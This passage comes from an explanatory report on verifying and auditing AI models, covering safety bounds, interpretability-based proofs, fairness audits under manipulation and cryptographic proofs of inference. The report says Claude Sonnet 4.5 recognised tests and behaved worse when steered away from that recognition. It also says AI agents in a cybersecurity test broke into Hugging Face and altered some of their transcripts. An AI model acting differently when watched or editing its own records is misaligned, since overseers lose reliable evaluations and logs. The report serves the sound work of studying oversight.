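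In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for rare harmful replies. They compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, and use the difference to choose which branches to explore. A poor choice can't make the result wrong, because the program adds up only the probabilities of harmful replies it has found. The true probability of a harmful reply is therefore at least that total.

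The experiments tested this method on models from Microsoft and Meta, the smallest with 3 billion weights, and allowed replies of up to 128 tokens. Each experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor. For one prompt, the method proved that the chance of a harmful reply was at least 1 in 750,000. A lower limit like this can prove that a model is capable of harm, but it can't prove that the model is safe. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful replies and could only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance was at most 10 percent. The true chance could be almost anywhere between 1 in 750,000 and 10 percent.

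The bounds from both methods apply to one exact prompt and no longer apply if a single word changes, whereas a worst-case robustness proof covers every input in a set, including one chosen by an attacker. BEAVER can extend its results by drawing prompts at random. For each of the five models, Wadhwa and colleagues showed with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the prompts in their email task were risky. This statistical claim covers only the collection of prompts they put together, and an attacker can use a prompt from outside it.

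Both methods also need the model's next-token probabilities, so an outsider who can see only a chatbot's text can't use either method. BEAVER's bounds assume that the model samples directly from those probabilities. The computation it needs also grows quickly with the length of the reply, and a typical chatbot answer is many times longer than 32 tokens.

### Faster proofs and harder questions

There are good reasons to expect verification to reach further. Checks that once took days now take less than two minutes, and a small team with a coding agent built a near-winning verifier in two months. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, and researchers are studying whether understanding a network's internal mechanisms can shorten proofs. Verifying the largest model may not be necessary. One proposal, made with the robot-question benchmark, is to use small verified networks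 to filter what goes into a larger system.

Speed doesn't help, however, if nobody can write down the property to be verified. Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that whether code is secure is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. BEAVER therefore relies on proxies. It counts a reply as toxic if a separate classifier gives it a score of at least 0.5, so the proof is about the classifier's score rather than toxicity itself. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, a reply counts as harmful if it names any of three software tools, even if the rest of it is a warning about the law.

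Some requirements are easy to state exactly. For example, a program can check whether a reply contains any of 3,294 listed email addresses, so a proof that a model never produces them would cover the requirement as intended. But the model's operator can use ordinary software to block those addresses before a reply reaches anyone, which is simpler than such a proof. This filter offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then remove it.

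The harm people worry about most usually depends on what happens after the model produces its output. The same command might delete a temporary file on one computer and a hospital's records on another. To prove that an agent will do no damage, a verifier would need an exact description of the agent's surroundings as well as its weights. Engineers can write such a description for a machine whose motion follows known equations, but nobody has one for a company's computer network or a person asking a chatbot for medical advice.

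## Can understanding a network's internal workings make it easier to verify?

Verifiers based on bound propagation work from a network's weights without using an explanation of what the network computes, which can create unnecessary work. To prove that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1, the methods in the previous chapter needed either a split or sloping bounds. Someone who recognises the formula as the absolute value of x can see immediately that it stays within 1.

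Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour through its internal computations. A correct explanation should show which inputs the network treats alike, so that a proof can cover them together instead of one by one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on transformers small enough to run on every possible input.

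### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each from a different random starting point, to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer, no ReLU units and a single attention head, so it performs the attention step only once. On average, the models answered correctly for 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

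They then reverse-engineered one model. Its attention score for a position rises steadily with the size of the number there, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The attention head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. Given 63, 62, 62 and 62, it puts about 53 percent of the weight on 63, more than on the three 62s combined. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of those. The other 150 models work the same way.

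Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a model's weights. The argument shows that, for any model with this design, the number is a sound lower bound, meaning it is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The brute-force program runs the model on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of cases by 64, and the longest lists this method could handle had four numbers.

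A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. For the list 20, 50, 30, 10, the program checks lists with the same largest number, 50, and the same last number, 10, but at most one other value, such as 20, 50, 20, 10 and 30, 50, 30, 10. If the model outputs 50 for all of these, it must also output 50 for the original list. The last number needs separate treatment because the model produces its output at that position. The program therefore never has to check a list with four different numbers.

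Still shorter proofs consider only pairs of numbers at a time and rely more heavily on the explanation. For example, numbers far below the largest get little attention, so the program can assume the worst about all of them at once without weakening the result too much.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
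| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with a cruder limit on leftover terms | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick applies to two quantities that depend on the same number. Suppose the first is 0 when that number is small and 10 when it is large, while the second is within 1 of 10 when the number is small and within 1 of 0 when it is large. Their sum is always at least 9. A program that finds the minimum of each separately gets 0 and −1, so it can prove only that the sum is at least −1. If it first moves the second quantity's average in each case (10 or 0) into the first, the first becomes 10 in both cases and the remainder of the second is at least −1, which proves that the sum is at least 9.

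Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the three-number proof and 100 variants of the shorter ones. They also tested the approach on 604 models trained on lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. But among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that more closely followed the simple "larger numbers get more attention" rule. A proof can therefore test an explanation, because an explanation that omits something important gives a poor bound.

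The operation counts leave out the time people spent working out the mechanism. For a single model this small, brute force is clearly less work. Finding the explanation is worth the effort when the same argument covers hundreds of models, or when the list is too long for brute force.

### Small errors that add up

Every explanation of these models leaves something out, such as the slight influence of a number's position in the list. A sound proof has to assume that the omitted parts do as much harm as possible. This assumption weakens the proof's guarantee only a little when one small term is omitted, but a great deal when many are.

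The attention scores, for instance, come from multiplying several matrices. A simple rule describes the final product with only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save work, but the proof would then have to allow for the worst possible combination of the separate errors. The resulting limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof establishes practically nothing about accuracy.

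The same thing happens with simple sums. A thousand leftover terms, each plus or minus 1, could add up to 1,000, but with random signs the total would typically be about 32 away from zero. A proof has to allow for 1,000 unless someone can show why the signs don't line up.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and that this will be a problem in networks with many layers. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that treat the unexplained parts as typical noise. This seems reasonable for estimating average accuracy, but it is less reassuring if somebody may have planted a backdoor, since an attacker could arrange for many small effects to add up when one trigger is present.

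### Testing explanations of other small networks

Researchers need a way to test explanations, because a false one can be convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, even though both explanations seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations, because the proofs account for many of the qualities of a good explanation.

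In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) uses a solver to test explanations of how a network works. The researcher writes the explanation as a short program, and the solver searches a bounded set of inputs for one where the program and the network give different outputs. One program was meant to describe how part of a network selects a single or double closing quotation mark. It matched the network on every example in a dataset, but the solver found a three-character input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the network output a single mark and the program output a double one. The solver searched a small ReLU network trained to imitate the original network, rather than the original itself.

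Somani could check a transformer with about 8,000 weights directly. It had learned to close quotations and brackets, with 128 possible inputs for each task. For each one, Somani extracted a circuit, meaning the part of the network that does that job, and verified four properties:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a reference program on every input.
- Changing irrelevant content does not change the answer.
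- Every connection in the circuit affects the answer for at least one input.
- No small change to the numbers just before the output step alters the answer.

Running the circuit on all 128 inputs is enough to check the first property. The last property needs a proof because there are infinitely many small changes.

### A circuit built to be checked

Somani then tried the same thing with a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Simple circuits extracted from the trained model were only nearly right. A circuit for quotations with 17 connections gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. A circuit for brackets got all 512 right only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, which made it hardly simpler than the full model.

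Ordinary attention also multiplies unknown quantities by each other, and at this size the resulting formulas were too hard for a solver. Somani therefore removed normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, and replaced two attention heads with short programs that select positions in the text by fixed rules. Somani retrained only the weights that carry the programs' output, so that training could not create a new route around the programs.

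The resulting circuit has three connections and uses only one of the two programs. Somani verified all four properties for it on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. With both programs in place, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose slightly, from 24.7 to 25.6.

The proof therefore applies to a constructed model and covers one narrow behaviour on a declared set of inputs. It compares only the scores for the two quotation marks, so the full model could still score another word higher. Somani also reports a counterexample outside the declared set.

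The proof also doesn't show how the original model closes quotations. When Somani disabled the same two attention heads in the original, it still chose the correct mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it evidently had another way of getting the answer.

Somani acknowledges that an auditor could check the 1,280 decisions by running the model. The proof adds the guarantee about small internal changes and the evidence that each connection matters. The method is promising mainly because developers might build important components to be checkable, much as large-spread training makes tree ensembles easier to verify. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a behaviour as broad as refusing dangerous requests.

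### Evidence from inside frontier models

For the most capable language models, interpretability offers evidence rather than proof. It analyzes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a particular text.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations when it tested the model in 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model did not take the harmful action in any of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but in more than 80 percent of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in the activations that might represent this suspicion. One was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then altered the model's activations as it ran to steer it away from these patterns.

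The model mentioned tests less often, and some of the patterns led to harmful actions in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5 percent in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, which suggests that the patterns were related to recognising tests.

Researchers disagree about what the result means. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the tests had been measuring the model's ability to recognise an evaluation. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and adds that even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11 percent. Either way, the original score of zero was a poor guide to how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test. An auditor with only black-box access could have read the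 model's remarks about being tested, but checking whether the suspicion affected its behaviour would have been much harder.

Other tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the trained pairs recover about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

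Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The auditors could confirm the fault by reading the data, so the finding did not depend on the descriptions being accurate.

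In another experiment, the model had to finish a rhyme, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model, which then often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, but it shows that at least some of what the tool describes influences the model's output.

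### How reliable the tools are

Training rewards these translation tools for descriptions that let the second copy reconstruct the activation accurately, not for true descriptions. Anthropic explains that reconstruction is a substitute for checking descriptions directly, which is impossible because nobody knows what an activation encodes. But the second copy could learn to reconstruct the activation even from a description that is consistently wrong.

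A description can contain false details, such as the name of a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions are usually right about the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring words. In their case studies, they used other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggested. An auditor should do the same, and treat a single striking description as a lead to follow up.

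Other ways of reading activations have their own weaknesses. Henry mentions a 2021 study in which a neuron in BERT, an older language model, seemed to represent one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. Henry also cites work on probes, small classifiers that look for a particular concept in the activations. Researchers with access to a probe, or control over the model's training, could make the probe miss every case it was supposed to catch.

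Sometimes the tool itself adds noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The original averaged measurements from many positions in a large body of text, and some very noisy measurements distorted the result. The new version mostly discards the noisy measurements and more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. An auditor using the older version could have missed some of those steps because of noise in the tool.

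The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026) says that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations.

Reading activations, even imperfectly, can help when the written record is unreliable. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. Henry notes that the agents had altered roughly 7 percent of the transcripts examined, though only in small ways. The investigators could not run the main model, and their 91-page report does not mention activations.

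### Whether a complete account is possible

A proof in the style of Gross and colleagues must account for everything in the network that could affect the property, or at least bound what remains unexplained. Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it would focus on problems where it could measure progress on today's models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the Sonnet 4.5 case as an example because simple steering worked better there than more complex methods.

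A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and explaining how the parts work together. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

Part of the reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic also increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved, and these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model at the time.

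Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a research essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. Cammarata argues that flawed architectures and weak tools produced the best-known evidence for a view many researchers held, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run out of room. In one older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised that share to 99 to 100 percent.

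In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the units have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how strongly a neuron must respond for the response to count.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could find mechanisms in large models much more easily, which would help with audits of all kinds. Proofs would still be difficult, because knowing that a neuron responds to boats does not bound the effects of its weak responses to other things, and a sound proof would have to account for all of those effects adding up across the network.

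## What can an auditor learn from a model's answers alone?

An auditor with black-box access, who sees only a model's answers, can measure how often it approves people, or how often it fails, by submitting a random sample of cases. The model's complexity does not affect the accuracy of that measurement. Complexity matters if the company might change the model after the audit, because the company can change how a flexible model treats people outside the sample without changing any answer the auditor has seen.

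### How many queries a random sample needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of female applicants a lender's model approves. The auditor draws n women at random from the applicant population, submits their details and counts the approvals. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the share in the sample differs from the true share by ε or more with a probability of at most

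2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the auditor accepts, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 2 percentage points (ε = 0.02) and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 3.69 / 0.0008, or about 4,600 queries. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so the number is the same for a scorecard and a network with a trillion weights. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent only about doubles the number.

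Estimating the demographic parity gap takes more queries because the errors for the two groups can add up. The same inequality, applied to the difference between two samples of equal size, requires about 9,200 people from each group for a margin of 2 points. If one group makes up 1 percent of applicants and the auditor can only draw from the whole population, the auditor would need about 920,000 records to find enough members of that group.

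Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no failures can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million cases takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4.7 million trials in total.

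At a thousand queries a second, 3 million trials take 50 minutes. If each trial is a long agent task that costs a dollar, the total is 3 million dollars. The limit also doesn't protect against someone who searches for the one input that makes the model fail.

### A model that changes after the audit

A company could pass an audit with one model and then deploy another. The auditor can repeat the old queries later, so the new model has to answer them the same way. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study how much freedom this leaves the company. They assume the auditor knows the population and the model class, such as all linear models that use certain features.

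A model is consistent with the audit if it belongs to that class and gives every answer the auditor received. Each consistent model has its own parity gap, and the range the audit leaves open is the difference between the highest and lowest of these gaps. The gap is 1 if the model approves every man and no woman, and −1 if it does the opposite, so the range can be as wide as 2. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if the auditor's estimate is within ε of the gap of every consistent model.

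For some classes, well-chosen queries achieve this quickly. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches a cut-off, and scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The auditor asks about a score of 500. If the model rejects that score, the cut-off must be higher, so the auditor asks about 750, and so on. The auditor needs at most ten queries to find the exact cut-off. The range is then zero, because any other cut-off would contradict one of the answers.

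If a class of models can produce any set of decisions, a manipulation-proof estimate can require far more queries than a simple one. In one example from Yan and Zhang, every model makes the same decisions for one group but can make any decisions for the other. If the second group has a million members, 24 random queries are enough to estimate the gap between the groups to within 25 percentage points with 90 percent confidence. A manipulation-proof estimate with the same margin takes at least 500,000 queries.

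Linear models are closer to the credit score example. If each group's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, an auditor can start from the average applicant, change one feature at a time and search for the value at which the decision flips. With 20 features, the published procedure needs roughly 500 queries to find a group's approval rate to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,600 for random sampling. But some of the procedure's queries may describe an applicant about 70,000 standard deviations from the average, which no real lender's form would accept.

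In principle, the best strategy is always to ask the question whose less helpful answer leaves the fewest questions still to ask. Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating how many queries this strategy needs is intractable in general. Their practical alternative repeatedly trains models to find those with the highest and lowest gaps among the models consistent with the answers so far. This is feasible for small linear models but takes a lot of computation for large networks.

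### When no choice of queries helps

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a class can fit any labels, no choice of queries beats random sampling. An answer about one person then reveals nothing about anyone else, and the range depends only on how many people the auditor asks about:

range = 2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried).

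After an auditor has queried 10 percent of each group, the range of possible gaps is still 1.8 out of 2, because the lender could approve every man and refuse every woman among the people not queried, or do the reverse. The auditor would have to query 98 percent of each group to guarantee the gap to within 2 percentage points. The same formula applies if the auditor doesn't know the model class, since the auditor can't rule out any set of decisions.

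Choosing queries carefully can still help an auditor who is worried about a change in only one direction. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company can widen an existing gap. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The lender could widen the gap by approving some of the 400 refused men or refusing some of the 500 approved women. If the auditor spends all 200 queries on these 900 people, the lender can still change its decisions for 700 of them, and the gap can grow by 70 percentage points. If the 200 queries are random, they cover only about 90 of the 900, and the gap can grow by 81 points.

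The range is 1.8 in both cases, but more of the targeted audit's range is on the side that favours women. This calculation is generous to the auditor because it assumes they already know which men the model refuses, when in practice they would have to ask about those men to find out.

Few real model classes can fit every possible set of labels. Godinot and colleagues therefore analyse a less flexible, artificial model that memorises the decisions for a limited number of people and refuses everyone else. If the model can memorise 500 decisions in a population of 1,000, even the best audit of 300 people barely brings the range down to 1.

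### Linear models and trees in practice

Godinot and colleagues then measured how flexible common models are, using a measure of capacity called Rademacher complexity. To compute it, a researcher labels each person by a coin flip, trains the model on those labels and checks how many it can reproduce. A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 means it reproduces every label. A model that gets 60 percent right scores 0.2.

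They tested linear models, perceptrons (the simplest kind of neural network), decision trees and boosted trees, with about 500 settings in total. For each setting, they simulated random audits of 10 percent of a dataset and estimated the remaining range.

| Dataset | People | What the model predicts | Highest capacity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentPerf | 395 | passing an exam | 1 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | reoffending | about 0.2 |
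| AdultIncome | 22,268 | income of $50,000 or more | 1 |

Linear models and perceptrons left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets, AdultIncome and COMPAS, whatever their settings. On StudentPerf, even these simple models could fit many of the labels, so they were harder to audit. Trees and boosted trees could reach the maximum capacity on StudentPerf and AdultIncome, and the room for manipulation then came close to its maximum too. No model had much capacity on COMPAS, presumably because many defendants have identical records and a model can't give identical records different answers.

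Decision trees are readable in principle, but they can therefore have as much capacity as a model that nobody can read. The trees in the experiments could be up to 128 tests deep, enough to give almost every person a separate leaf. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, far too few to memorise coin flips for 22,268 people. An auditor who learns only that a lender uses a decision tree has learned very little, and should ask for a binding limit on the tree's depth or number of leaves.

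Companies that only want accurate predictions will often choose models that are easy to audit. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best on new data had low capacity and left a range close to zero. But a dishonest company could choose the most manipulable setting instead, and Godinot and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent, except for trees and linear models on the student data.

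That figure understates how much accuracy a company would lose by cheating, because it compares the most accurate model available under each setting. A replacement that discriminated as much as the audit allowed would be much less accurate. For example, a lender that approved every man outside the audit would lose a lot of money on bad loans. The range shows what an audit fails to rule out, which may be much more than a company would want to do. In experiments by Verma and colleagues, companies limited to logistic regression or neural networks could not widen the gap as much as the theory allows for a company without such limits. Larger audits reduced the possible change but did not eliminate it.

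### Honest updates and dishonest answers

The framework assumes that the auditor knows the model class and that the company won't have good reasons to change its answers. Ajarra and Basu question both assumptions in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026). They call the 2022 condition overly restrictive, because fixing enough answers to guarantee the gap can fix almost the whole model. A lender would then have trouble updating its model when the economy changed.

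In this version, the auditor doesn't know the class of the current model, but the company declares which class its next model will come from. The auditor estimates the current parity gap and looks for models in the new class that have the same gap. The new model can change individual decisions as long as the gap stays the same. This suits a regulator who cares only about approval rates by group, but it doesn't protect an applicant whose approval becomes a refusal while someone else in the same group gets a loan.

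*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) changes the queries so that each contains one person from every protected group and the auditor doesn't see the individual predictions. This makes it harder for the auditor to copy the model, and the risk of copying is one reason companies resist audits. Accurate explanations, if the company supplies them, can also help the auditor rule out some of the models that fit the answers alone.

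*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) extends the idea of consistent models to language models. The auditor trains smaller classifiers that roughly match the language model's scores on the queries so far, then looks at the range of parity gaps among them. This can help the auditor choose the next query, but it gives a weaker guarantee than the original framework because the language model is not one of the small classifiers and may behave differently from all of them.

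A company could give the auditor false answers while giving its customers the real ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor can detect this by knowing some of the right answers in advance. If the auditor's knowledge is public, the company can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor needs a private set of labelled cases.

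Suppose two groups have 500 members each, and a model approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. To hide the gap, the company can turn 50 refusals in the second group into approvals, which changes 5 percent of the model's answers. If some of the altered answers happen to be correct, the error rate rises by less than 5 points. The auditor will notice the increase if all honest models for the task have nearly the same error rate, but not if their error rates differ by 10 points.

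Experiments with models that predict employment from US census data and models that recognise features of celebrities' faces followed this pattern. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the amount they could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles, an easy task on which models perform similarly. For the other tasks shown, companies could still hide some unfairness in the largest audits.

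### Committing to one model

Cryptography can remove most of this uncertainty without revealing the model. The company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and finding a different model that matches it is computationally infeasible. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else about it.

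Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, set out a secure order for the steps:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample and sends it to the company.
3. The company proves that the committed model meets the standard on that sample.

A company that saw the sample before committing could train a model to do well on those cases and badly elsewhere, and its proof would still be valid.

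Once the company has committed, only one model is possible, so capacity no longer matters and simple random sampling works again. Suppose the standard allows an error rate of 5 percent and the auditor samples 10,000 cases. If the auditor passes any model with errors in up to 7 percent of the sample, a model whose true error rate is above 9 percent has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing. With 40,000 cases, these two thresholds fall to 6 and 7 percent.

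After the audit, the company can attach a proof to each decision, showing that the committed model produced it. Spot checks may be enough, because if the company used another model for 1 percent of its decisions, 300 random checks would expose the substitution with 95 percent probability, provided the company could not predict which decisions the auditor would check.

Such a proof shows that the computation was done correctly, but not that the inputs were true. If a lender calculates an applicant's "payment history score" itself and enters the wrong number, the committed model will process it and the proof will still be valid. The sampling result also goes out of date if the applicant population changes. A language model can behave differently when it detects a test, even if its weights never change.

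### What the proofs cost

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that these proofs are slow because the company has to rewrite the model's arithmetic as equations, commit to the intermediate results and show that they satisfy the equations. Much of the work involves long sums, because each entry in a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck proves a sum of 2ᵏ terms in k rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. The verifier sends a random number in each round, and a false total has only a tiny chance of passing every round. The verifier finishes in milliseconds to seconds, but the company has to process every term.

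The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues with a comparison in *Sable* (2026), which presents its own proof system. A100 and H100 are Nvidia graphics processors. The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so small differences mean little.

| Proof system | Weights in the model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 124 million | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds | servers without graphics processors |
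| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | one A100 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds | one H100 |
| Sable | 32 billion | 0.015 to 0.024 seconds | a graphics processor faster than an A100 |

The two largest models take the least time per token to prove, partly because proof methods and hardware have improved quickly. An audit with 4,600 queries of 1,000 tokens each would take about three weeks at zkLLM's speed, but about a day at Sable's. Sable's proofs do not yet hide the weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret could not use them. According to *Sable*, another system, FlashProve, hides the weights and takes about as long per weight used. FlashProve was tested on a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

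With the same proof system, larger models take longer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times of 104, 222 and 526 seconds for the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, using 16 tokens of text and no graphics processor. The large version has about six times as many weights as the small one and took five times as long.

Proving time can also grow much more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the main proving work for 512 tokens rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as the model grew from 125 million to 13 billion weights, which is about 8 times the time for 104 times the weights. For models with between one and two billion weights, softmax took more than half of that time. Softmax is a step in attention, and the time needed to prove it depends heavily on the length of the text. Committing to the weights took a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour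 for the largest model, but a company only has to do this once per model.

Storage is another requirement. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial language-model services, needs about 32 bytes of stored data per weight, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

Most of these systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies usually run models with floating-point numbers, which round differently. A company therefore has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and an auditor must test that same version.

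A company can prove a limit on a model's unfairness without proving thousands of separate decisions. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculate a limit on the parity gap from the model's weights and two facts about the population: how much the groups' averages differ on each feature, and how far individuals can be from their group's average. They proved this limit for a hidden network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. They estimate that an earlier method based on individual decisions would take about four days for a network with 62,000 weights. The limit holds for any population that matches the two facts, but it can be well above the true gap because it assumes the worst case in every layer.

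Auditors who can accept a weaker guarantee have faster options. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the company commits to every intermediate value but reveals only those along selected paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 6 milliseconds and the check 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full zkLLM proof. However, the check may miss tampering outside the selected paths.

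Xia and colleagues describe other options that avoid full proofs. Special hardware can certify which program it ran, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several providers can run the same model and compare answers, which works if at least one of them is honest. Comparing a model's activations with a stored fingerprint takes little computation, but provides only statistical evidence that the company is using the right model.

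## Is it better to explain a complex model or to use a simpler one?

Companies often offer explanations of a complex model's decisions when they won't hand over the model itself. An explanation is only useful as audit evidence if it describes the model correctly, which is hard to check without access to the model. Some researchers therefore argue that important decisions should be made with models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

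### What auditors receive

Suppose a lender's neural network refuses an applicant. The lender might explain the refusal in one of four ways:

- Feature scores divide the decision among the applicant's features, for example by giving debt most of the blame. SHAP, a popular tool, bases the scores on Shapley values. Another, LIME, makes many small changes to the applicant's details and fits a linear model to the network's answers.
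- A counterfactual is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as owing 1,000 less.
- A local rule gives a range of similar cases that nearly all get the same decision, such as "debt above 45 and income below 60". A method called Anchors produces rules of this kind.
- A surrogate model, often a small decision tree, imitates the network for all applicants. Developers usually report how often the two agree.

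### How a surrogate can be wrong about one group

A surrogate that agrees with the network 95 percent of the time can still be badly wrong about a small group. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The surrogate disagrees with the network on 50 applicants, and all 50 could be in group B, which would make it wrong about half of that group.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Parity gap |
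|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 540 of 900 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 points |
| Surrogate tree | 540 of 900 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0 points |

The tree matches the network on everyone in group A but approves 50 people in group B whom the network refuses. The two models agree on the other 950 of the 1,000 cases, or 95 percent. An auditor who studied only the tree would conclude that the lender treats the groups equally.

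*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this, that the error in the surrogate's parity gap equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where an extra approval counts as +1 and an extra refusal as −1. Here, the averages are 0 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a surrogate can also get the gap right while getting the model's decisions about many individuals wrong.

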